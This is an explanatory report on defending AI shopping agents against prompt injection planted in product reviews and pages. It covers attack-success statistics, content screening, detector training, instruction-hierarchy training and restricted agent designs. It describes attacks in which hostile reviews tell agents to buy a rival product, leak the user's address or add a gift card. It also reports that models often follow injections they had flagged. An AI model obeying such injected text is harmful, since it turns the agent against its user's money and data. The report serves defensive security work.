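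| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 1 | Not given | About 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Function calls; connectors | Not given | Not given | About 9%; 0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Web pages, code and email | Not given | Not given | 0.7% | Google |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | Up to 15 | Not given | 2.3% | Gray Swan |

None of these tests measures how an agent handles hostile reviews in an online shop. The tests also differ too much for a reader to rank the three companies by comparing one row for each.

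The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that Gray Swan's benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. For the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude included checks on what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they take effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the resulting 0% attack success rate "a big deal".

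No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but by the arithmetic above, the true success rate on similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. That limit assumes that the 129 are a fair sample, and it applies only to an agent with the same safeguards. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without those safeguards should start from the 3.70% rate.

That 3.70% is probably a share of attempts, not of scenarios, since four of the 129 scenarios would be 3.10% and five would be 3.88%. In an earlier version of the test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. If Anthropic counted the same way for Opus 5, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be well above 3.70%.

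An agent's setting can affect its vulnerability to prompt injection more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A shopping agent that works from screenshots is more like the screen-operating agent, so the coding result is not a good estimate of its risk.

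The GPT figure of 0.05% is the lowest in the table, but it measures direct injection, so it is the least relevant to reviews. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The pattern was similar in a 2025 competition, where indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

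The function-call and connector figures come from the security vendor NeuralTrust, which quotes robustness scores of 0.910 and 1.000, respectively, from OpenAI's system card. The table is based on the assumption that each score is the share of attacks the model resisted. A function call is a model's request for other software to carry out an action, and a connector links the model to a service such as email. VentureBeat describes OpenAI's connector test for the previous model, GPT-5.5, as a single score against known attacks. If OpenAI kept that design, GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect connector score has the same weakness as the replayed texts in BrowseSafe++.

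The 20.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a comparison that Anthropic, a competitor, published. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, though the benchmark belongs to an outside firm.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports Google's 0.7% figure. In a post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but says he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant. He also says Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

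The 2.3% comes from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models' safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Argon had the best injection result, its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon had 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst, at 94.3%. Buyers can use these results to choose Argon or Carbon over Nemotron, but the 0.2-point difference between Argon and Carbon is too small to guide a purchase.

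Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works closely with the companies it tests. The competition paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan's results are more independent than a developer's own, but a buyer with much at stake should still run a separate test.

Newer models may do better than the table suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who switches to any of these models should repeat the shop test, because the published results don't cover the developer's tools or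 the pages the agent will read.

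## Screening content and training models to ignore it

If tests show that hostile reviews sometimes manipulate an agent, its developer can try to keep such text from reaching it or choose a model that ignores it. Neither approach does much against false claims that contain no instructions. The shop can act first, before any agent opens the page.

### What a shop can remove

If a shop accepts reviews only as plain text, reviewers can't use styling to hide words. Sellers' descriptions are harder to clean because they may contain HTML. Google treats white text on a white background, off-screen text and text with a font size of zero as spam, but it exempts expandable sections and text meant for screen readers. Stripping out everything invisible would break some of a shop's own menus and remove picture descriptions for blind customers. It's safer to remove only the text-hiding styles in sellers'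 HTML.

The shop can also hold any review that addresses an AI system until a person has read it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their enlarged set, which suggests that a short list of phrases would catch most of them. But they found those injections by searching for known phrases, so new wording could still get past a list. A list also catches innocent text, which is why a person should check each match. Only 43% of the passages that matched their phrases in the web archive were injections. A shop has fewer tutorials than the web as a whole, but people who review a smart speaker have good reason to mention AI assistants and quote commands to them.

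Requiring a purchase makes attacks more expensive. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* require customers to have spent $50 by credit or debit card in the past 12 months before they can post reviews, answer questions or cast "helpful" votes. The rule on votes also makes it harder to push a hostile review to the top. But the $50 can be spent on anything, so an attacker who already shops at Amazon pays nothing extra to review a rival's kettle. If a shop accepted reviews only from people who had bought the product, the attacker would have to buy a kettle for each account.

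Amazon says it analyses every review before posting it, using machine learning and human investigators, to stop fake reviews, manipulated ratings and fake accounts. On its *Customer Reviews* page, it also bans any review "designed to mislead or manipulate customers". A review that manipulates a customer's agent plausibly breaks that rule, but a filter that looks for fake praise may miss an instruction in an otherwise ordinary review. Yelp uses language models to flag inappropriate reviews to its staff. Those models read the hostile text too, so an attacker can try to instruct them. The fraudulent advertiser that Unit 42 found tried the same tactic.

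Moderators already miss many ordinary fakes. Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, from the British consumer organisation, cites government research in which roughly one in seven e-commerce reviews in popular categories was fake. Signs of machine writing don't identify these fakes reliably, because some honest reviewers use AI too. Amazon and Trustpilot allow that if the experience is genuine, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

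A shop can also state in the page's code who wrote each passage. Google already accepts paid links only if the site marks them in its code. A similar mark on reviews would help an agent's software keep its record of where each passage came from, but only if the agent's developers used the mark. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing offers a code attribute that controls which parts of a page appear in search snippets and AI summaries. A shop could use it to keep reviews out of those summaries, but that would exclude honest reviews too.

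Search engines also penalise sites that carry injected text. In 2024, Bing introduced a rule that punishes prompt injection with demotion or delisting, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Microsoft expanded the rule into a full section in February 2026. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search results, but it added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

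These policies give a shop a reason to check its reviews, because they also cover spam that users post, which Google says site owners often don't know about. But the penalties affect only search results, so they don't protect a browser agent that opens the shop directly.

### Whether fake-review law applies

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule bars businesses from writing or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter with that rule attached, gives a company five business days to describe how it will comply. EU law forbids traders to submit or commission false consumer reviews to promote products. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans reviews that falsely claim to reflect a genuine experience, and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable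 steps against fakes.

A seller who posts a fake review containing an instruction to AI agents probably breaks all three sets of rules, because the claimed experience is false. But a real customer who adds the same instruction to an honest review may break none of them. Whether the instruction itself counts as deception when only software acts on it appears to be untested in all three places. Even where the law clearly applies, enforcing it requires finding the person behind the account.

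### How a detector learns from paired pages

If the shop lets a hostile review through, the agent's software can run a detector over the page before the model reads it. The detector scores the page, and the software treats the page as an attack if the score is above a chosen threshold. A developer can prompt a general model such as GPT-6 Astra to act as the detector, or train a small model for the purpose.

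Injections are hard to detect because ordinary pages are full of harmless instructions. If the attacked pages in the training data come from one source and the clean pages from another, the detector may learn to tell the sources apart instead. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues trained their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages from BrowseSafe++, each made up of an attacked page and a copy without the injection. An "Add to basket" button appears in both, so the detector can't use it to identify the attack.

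If f(x) is the detector's score for page x, training tries to minimise

L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · ln(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no answers. The final term penalises the detector when the attacked page doesn't score clearly higher than its copy. The margin m is 0.5, and the term's weight, λ, is 0.75 for the text detector. If the attacked page scores 2.0, the logarithm is 0.85 when its copy scores 1.8 and 0.03 when its copy scores −2.0.

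The trained text detector splits a page into overlapping 512-token windows and scores the page by its highest-scoring window. Two hundred harmless reviews therefore don't dilute the score of one hostile review.

The table compares it with two general models that received only a written detection policy. Recall is the share of attacked pages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two, with 100 as a perfect score. The recall column is calculated from the published figures.

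| Detector | Page format | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 94% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 91.30 | 15.10% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 91.55 | 13.82% | 96% |
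| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 86.50 | 4.03% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Markdown | 84.89 | 3.77% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Accessibility tree | 84.44 | 4.84% | 77% |

On HTML, Astra catches nearly as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard but wrongly flags one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 raises fewer false alarms than Astra but misses about a fifth of the attacks. Its figures leave out the 4% to 5% of pages for which it gave no valid answer, mostly because it refused.

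BrowseSafe-Guard, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, is also much cheaper. Screening 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 on a rented processor, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. A separate version for screenshots has an F1 of 93.32 and wrongly flags 6.08% of clean pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of four general models tested on screenshots, had an F1 of 78.70 and flagged 28.08% of clean pages, but that test didn't include Astra or Opus 5.5.

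These are the developers' own results on their own data. They trained BrowseSafe-Guard on 29,500 pairs and tested it on 9,175 others from the same collection, an advantage the general models didn't have. Because a language model rewrote everything on the page except the injection, the detector may also have partly learned to spot the one passage with a different style. A test on ordinary live pages would show how much this affects the results.

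A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. On Markdown, it lowers BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate from 7.40% to 0.88%, but recall drops from about 94% to 84%. On HTML, recall drops by only about one percentage point.

The format also affects which attacks a detector finds. Every format contained the full injection, but recall on Markdown was 14 to 16 points lower for three types of attack, including attempts to override the user's preferences, and only 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. A shopping agent that reads Markdown is therefore more exposed to the attacks that look most like product advice.

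### Why most alarms are false

Half of the pages in that test contained an attack. On the web, the share is far lower, and this changes what a flag means. If π is the share of pages with an attack, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an agent reads a million pages and 1 in 10,000 contains an injection. With 98% recall, BrowseSafe-Guard catches 98 of the 100 injected pages. It also wrongly flags 1.35% of the 999,900 clean pages, or about 13,500, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If 1 in 100 pages contains an injection, it catches 9,800 of them and wrongly flags about 13,400 clean pages, so about 42% of its flags are correct.

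| Detector, on HTML | Correct flags if 1 page in 10,000 is attacked | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 2, as in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.7% | 42% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.07% | 6% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 17% | 95% |

At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in the web archive, about 8 pages per million, only about one in 1,700 BrowseSafe-Guard flags would be correct.

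A flag is still informative. When 1 page in 10,000 is attacked, a flagged page is about 70 times more likely than average to contain an attack, and an unflagged page is about 50 times less likely. But the response to a flag has to cause little disruption, because nearly all flagged pages are harmless.

Blocking whole pages can make an agent fail ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that read Markdown, and replaced each flagged page with a notice. On clean pages, the agent completed 91.21% of its tasks, down from 97.85%. On attacked pages, the original injections succeeded 1.37% of the time, down from 4.00%. If 1 task in 10,000 involved an attack, blocking would prevent about three successful attacks per million tasks and cause about 66,000 more ordinary tasks to fail. A theft is much worse than a failed search, but preventing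 one probably doesn't justify about 25,000 failed tasks.

The detector also gave limited protection against an attacker who could revise the text. After up to 64 attempts, the success rate was 84.18% with the detector and 93.55% without it. Nearly all successful attacks were on pages the detector had passed.

Blocking can even help an attacker. A rival could put an obvious injection in a review of the competing kettle, so that agents block the product page and never consider the kettle. Since the detector scores each window separately, the software could remove only the suspicious passage, so the agent would lose one review rather than the whole page. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well this works.

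### Marking text as untrusted

Text that passes the detector enters the model's context, but the developer can still mark it as untrusted by enclosing it in special markers or by using the message type that the model's maker reserves for tool results. The developer can also repeat the user's request after the page, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user.

Markers work best on a model that has learned their meaning in training. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) warns that other models may not follow the markers. It also says repeating the developer's instructions helps a little against hostile users but doesn't address indirect injection.

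*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that companies train their models to give more weight to messages from the developer and the user than to tool results. If an agent's software mislabels search results by pasting them into the user's message, that training makes the model more likely to obey a hostile review. An attacker can try to get the same effect by imitating the software's markers inside a review, so the software should remove any copies of its markers from web text before adding the real ones.

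### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this kind of training in 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow an order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy, using invented conflicts between instructions from different sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy from three levels to five.

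OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express it as a rule. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources from highest priority to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfies source i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model ignores a lower-priority instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-priority one. Suppose the user asks for a kettle under $40 with good reviews, and a hostile review tells agents to post the user's address. If the developer has forbidden the agent to share personal details, the two instructions conflict and the model should ignore the one in the review.

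But the review might tell agents to buy a certain $39 kettle. If that kettle has good reviews, the instruction is compatible with the user's request, and the rule would let the model follow it. This fits Wang and colleagues' results for goals close to the user's own. A stricter rule would have the model treat instructions in web text only as information, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several methods that train models to do this.

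Guo and colleagues taught the ranking by giving GPT-5-Mini simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that ordinary code could mark as passed or failed. A second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them until they were likely to fool the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and the model failed those if it refused. When the researchers left these tasks out, the trained model's average helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

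| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test, fixed texts | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injection | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of chats in which graders preferred it to the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers provide the strongest evidence, because they could revise their attempts and earned a bounty for success. They made more attempts per task against the trained model, an average of 52 compared with 33. But they attacked tasks like the PIN one, not web pages. The perfect score on injections comes only from fixed texts, and the gain on the public test is just three points. Training on priority clearly helps when instructions conflict, but it is still uncertain how much it helps a shopping agent.

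Other work also gives reason for caution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models failed to follow the intended order of priority among instructions. *IH-Benchmark* notes that an earlier test, IHEval, gives the model prewritten tool results instead of letting it choose and run the tools itself.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether reminders in the context help. Repeating the higher-priority instruction made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the trained model, such measures improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. A developer should therefore retest old reminders after switching to a more robust model.

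### Recognising an injection and still following it

A model may identify an injection and still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests, one asking whether the page contained an injection and the other asking the model to carry out a user's task on the page. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of those (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

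Going by the published scores, the 15 models flagged about 78% of all attacked Markdown pages on average. They flagged the injections they followed nearly as often as injections in general, so being able to recognise an attack seems to have done little to protect them. The comparison is rough because some models account for many more of the 11,035 cases than others.

| Model | Attacked pages that it both flagged and followed |
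|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.74% |

The model that judged the runs counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or an attempted action, so these percentages aren't attack success rates. The agents also had instructions to finish the task without pausing for confirmation. In the adaptive test, where an attack had to achieve the attacker's full goal to count as a success, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 2% of tasks.

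The gap probably exists because the detection prompt instructs the model to look for attacks, while the agent's prompt instructs it to complete its task. A model's detection score therefore doesn't show how safe it is as an agent, so developers have to measure both.

The gap also suggests a defence: asking the same model again in a separate call with no task to finish. Sonnet 5 would flag about 98% of attacked Markdown pages this way, but also 21% of clean ones. Checking the agent's output may be more practical than checking every page. When Guo and colleagues had the trained GPT-5-Mini review its own responses, human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%. The drop, from about 31 tasks to 19, could be due to chance.

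## Building agents so that injected text has little power

Detectors and training cannot guarantee that a model will ignore a hostile review, so developers can also design the agent to limit the harm a hijacked model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their designs gives up some of the agent's abilities.

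### A product recommender, built three ways

One of their case studies is a tool that recommends products. The user names a category, such as toasters, and the tool searches one online store, reads the reviews and summarises each product's good and bad points. It can't buy anything. The main attacker is someone who writes a review to promote a product or discredit a rival. The threat model also includes users who try to make the tool embarrass its owner, but that is direct injection.

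The simplest design puts all of a product's reviews into one prompt. It takes no effort from the user, but a single malicious review can change the whole summary and even cause it to recommend a different product.

In the second design, the model quotes a review for each good or bad point. The user can then check the claims, but has to read the quotations and perhaps count them to see how many customers made each complaint. Quotations also don't show why the model passed over a product, so the user may not notice an attack that discredits a rival.

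The third design, called map-reduce, uses a separate model call for each review. Each call may report only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and a later step adds up the reports and lists the best products. A hostile review can still claim every good quality for its own product, but so can an ordinary fake review. Someone has to choose the categories in advance, though, and a person buying a first kettle may not think to ask about limescale. A model can suggest categories, as long as it does so before reading any reviews.

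An agent that also buys the product needs more than this. The table applies five of the paper's six patterns to the kettle purchase.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What it gives up | What a hostile review can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees the results | Choosing a kettle by its reviews | Nothing |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it opens a page | Changing course when a page holds a surprise | Change the details of a planned action, such as which kettle to buy |
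| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each review and returns a restricted answer | Anything outside the chosen categories | Affect the score of its own product |
| Dual model | One model acts, and another reads the reviews but has no tools | Letting the acting model reason about what reviewers wrote | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any reviews | Cases that the program didn't foresee | Corrupt the values that the program uses |

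The sixth pattern removes the user's words from the context once the agent has turned them into a request. It protects against malicious users rather than instructions injected through reviews.

Under plan-then-execute, for example, a review can't add a step that posts the user's address, but it can still influence which kettle the agent buys, which is often all a dishonest seller wants.

### One model reads and another acts

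In the strictest version of the dual-model pattern, the acting model can pass along the reading model's findings but can't read them. That works for showing a summary to the user, but not for choosing a kettle by its reviews. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the rule. It lets the reading model answer the acting model in four forms, which, like those in Nikolić and colleagues' masking system, leave no room for an instruction.

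| Permitted form | Example question about a kettle review |
|---|---|
| Whole number | How strongly does the reviewer support this kettle, from 0 to 10? |
| Decimal number | How many litres does the reviewer say it holds? |
| Yes or no | Does the reviewer report a leak? |
| Choice from a fixed list | Which part failed: the lid, the switch, the element or none? |

The developer writes the fixed list of options in advance, so an attacker can select an option but can't add one. Several answers can be sent together, but Jacob and colleagues keep each series of answers short, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message. For the same reason, a range of 0 to 10 is safer than allowing any whole number.

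Their shopping agent works as follows:

1. When the agent opens a product page, it passes each review to the reading model, which has no control over what the agent does next.
2. The reading model returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10. One says how strongly the review supports the product, and the other says how relevant and coherent the review is.
3. The agent calculates the median of each number across all the reviews and counts the reviews, so that it knows when it has only a few.
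4. The acting model sees the medians, the count and the rest of the product page, and chooses the next click.

Jacob and colleagues tested this design in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products taken from a real site. The store has no reviews, so they used GPT-4o to write some. For each of 500 shopping requests, they added an injection to one review of the product the user wanted. The injection instructed the agent to leave the page and buy something else.

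| Agent, using GPT-4o | Task success without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reviews directly | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Receives only the numbers | 22.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran each request five times and counted a result only if it occurred in at least three runs. They calculated attack success from the products that the agent had reliably chosen before the attack, so the 31.7% isn't a share of all 500 requests. Task success rose only from 109 to 112 requests, which could easily be chance. Both agents failed most tasks because success required a product that matched the request in every respect.

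The zero is more convincing than most such results because the design kept the injected words from reaching the model that chose the clicks. But the protection covers only reviews. The same model still reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description, so a seller could put the same instruction there. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict the seller's text too, as Nikolić and colleagues do with their labelled placeholders.

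The experiment also provides only weak evidence that an agent loses nothing by ignoring what reviewers say. A model invented the reviews, and they may have contained little that would help a shopper choose. In another of the paper's case studies, an agent repaired software using bug reports, where the details matter much more. The same kind of separation cut attack success from 98.9% to zero, but it also cut task success from 68.3% to 45.0%. The loss for a shopping agent probably falls between these cases, depending on whether the user wants a well-rated kettle or one that someone with arthritis can lift.

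Restricting agents to numbers and fixed choices would limit a research agent the most, because its output is text. It could still count how many pages report a fault, but it couldn't explain an argument.

### How far one review can move a score

Restricted answers also make it possible to calculate the most that an attacker can achieve. Suppose that a kettle has 50 reviews and a separate model call turns each one into a score from 1 to 5. If a hostile review completely controls its own call, it can change that score by at most 4. The mean therefore moves by at most

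4 / 50 = 0.08 stars

If a model scores each review separately from 1 to 5 stars and the scores are then averaged, m hostile reviews out of n can shift the mean by at most 4m/n stars, whatever text they contain. The four planted reviews that worked so well on Zendel and colleagues' page of 120 reviews could then move the mean by at most about 0.13 stars.

This limit holds only if the agent scores each review in a separate call. If one call receives all 50 reviews and returns 50 scores, a single hostile review can determine every score. The mean could then move by as much as 4 stars, which is 50 times the limit. Ordinary code should also split the page into reviews, using the page's structure. If a model split the page, one review written to look like ten might receive ten scores.

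A shift of at most 0.08 stars can still change a close decision. If 49 honest reviews average 4.2 stars, a hostile score of 1 lowers the mean to about 4.14, and a rival at 4.15 moves ahead. Against a rival at 4.0, an attacker would need four hostile reviews out of 50. The limit is also weak for new products, because one review out of five can move the mean by up to 0.8 stars.

The median, which Jacob and colleagues use, is harder for a few reviews to shift. But it can hide a real problem. If 40 customers give a kettle five stars and ten give it one star because it leaks, the median is still 5, while the mean is 4.2.

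Both measures discard the reasons behind a score. One customer may give two stars because the parcel was late, and another because the kettle gave them an electric shock. The developer can recover some of this information by adding a yes-or-no question about safety faults and counting the answers, but a rule that limits the influence of a false report also limits the influence of a true one. If the agent rejects any kettle with a single "yes", one false review can exclude a competitor's product. If it requires five, the first four customers to report a dangerous kettle have no effect.

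No arrangement of models solves the problem of many false reviews. An attacker who posts 30 of a product's 50 reviews from separate accounts can move the mean rating by up to 2.4 stars without writing any instructions. Defending against this depends on the shop's ability to find and remove fake reviews.

### Checking where each value came from

Scores protect the choice of kettle, but an order also needs an address and a payment method. The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) controls which information the agent may use for each of these. It implements the code-then-execute pattern.

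For the kettle request, the planning model might write a program with four steps:

1. Search the shop for kettles under $40.
2. Have the reading model score every review.
3. Choose the kettle with the highest mean score.
4. Order that kettle for delivery to the address in the user's account.

The order of the steps is the program's control flow, which the planning model sets from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted text. The values passed between steps, such as scores and product names, are the program's data flow, and some of them come from untrusted text.

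*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the reading model has no tools and that separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program. The interpreter records the origin of each value and checks it against the developer's rules before every tool call. One rule might allow reviews to influence which kettle the agent orders, but require the delivery address to come from the user's account. If an address from a review ended up in step 4, the interpreter would block the order.

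CaMeL can restrict the data a tool receives, which is more precise than turning the tool on or off. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives email as an example. If an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can let the agent send email but block a message that contains data from the wrong source.

According to *Open Challenges*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed a comparable share of tasks. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, put the loss in usefulness at several percentage points. Both papers describe a moderate loss, but AgentDojo doesn't test agents that shop using reviews.

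CaMeL leaves some problems unsolved:

- It can't judge whether a permitted value is true. Reviews are supposed to affect step 3, so a false score can lead to the wrong kettle without breaking a rule.
- The planning model can't read what the reading model finds, as Jacob and colleagues point out. If a page reveals that the kettle comes without its base, the program can respond only if the planner foresaw the possibility.
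- Its programs use a restricted form of the Python language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.
- Someone has to write the rules. If a rule allows the delivery address to come from a web page, the interpreter will enforce that mistake faithfully.

### Limiting sites, actions and spending

Developers can also limit what an agent does without redesigning how it reads. As with approvals, ordinary software has to enforce these limits.

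A list of allowed sites is more useful if it has separate rules for reading pages and sending data. An agent might compare kettles on many sites but enter personal details only at the shop the user has chosen. This restriction would have stopped Kankaala's agent from filling in the phishing form. Reading needs some limits too, since even opening a page can leak data.

An attack can also take place entirely on an approved site, so the developer has to restrict what the agent can do there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent narrow tools instead of general ones. An agent that buys kettles could have one tool that orders a product to the saved address and no tool that accepts a new address or posts a reply. A review could not then redirect the parcel, even if the agent tried to follow its instructions. The drawback is that users have to place the order themselves when they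 want to send a gift to someone else.

A spending cap limits how much money a hijacked agent can lose. A cap on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent with a $40 limit could place ten orders and spend $400. The developer also needs to limit the total or the number of orders. None of these limits prevents harms that add little or no spending. A kettle sent to the wrong address costs the same as one sent to the right address, and the fake $6 candle from Manić's test would fit within almost any budget.

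### What an approval has to show

Asking the user to approve a purchase can catch many of the remaining problems, but only if the user sees them. Unit 42 describes a scenario in which hidden text on a discount site makes an agent add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the user's basket. If the approval screen shows only the total, the agent can pass off the extra $100 as tax or fees. The researchers wrote the scenario with the help of language models and don't claim to have seen such a theft, but it is still a fair test of an approval screen's design.

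The table lists what a useful approval screen would show. The last row is a suggestion based on attacks described below.

| What the screen shows | What the user could notice |
|---|---|
| Each item, with its quantity, price and seller | An added gift card or a second kettle |
| Tax and delivery on separate lines | An unexplained charge within the total |
| The full delivery address, with a warning if it is new | A redirected parcel |
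| The business that will receive the money | Payment to someone other than the seller |
| The cheapest product that met the request, and the agent's reason for rejecting it | A dearer product chosen because of a false claim |

Ordinary software should fill in the first four rows from the shop's own order, because a hijacked model that writes the summary can leave out the gift card. The approval should apply only to the order on the screen, so that any later change requires a new approval.

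The more often an agent asks the user for approval, the less useful each request becomes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people may not read requests they find annoying. They also note that checking details is harder with a voice assistant than on a computer screen. Asking once, before payment, is better than asking at every click.

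Some actions shouldn't depend on an agent or a shopper. In Unit 42's other hypothetical scenario, hidden text in a listing makes an agent request a refund for a product nobody has returned. Requiring the customer's approval wouldn't help if the customer were part of the fraud, so the retailer's refund system has to check for itself that the product was returned before it pays.

### What a signed order proves

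Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, gives approvals a standard, signed form. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards.

A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy certain items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A closed mandate covers one exact order, while an open mandate sets limits for an order that the agent chooses later.

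If the user is present, the shop signs the order and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen where the user can approve it. No language model may run this screen. If the user will be absent, they approve an open mandate in advance. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check them against the user's limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available payment limits, including permitted sellers, a price range and a total budget.

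AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* starts from the same assumption as the design patterns. It treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are supposed to contain the damage when an agent makes a bad choice.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved an order and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers the order but not the reviews and listings that led the agent to choose it, so it is just as valid on an order for the wrong kettle as on an order for the right one. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a durable record of consent. That record can help settle whether a buyer agreed to an order, but not whether an attacker influenced the choice.

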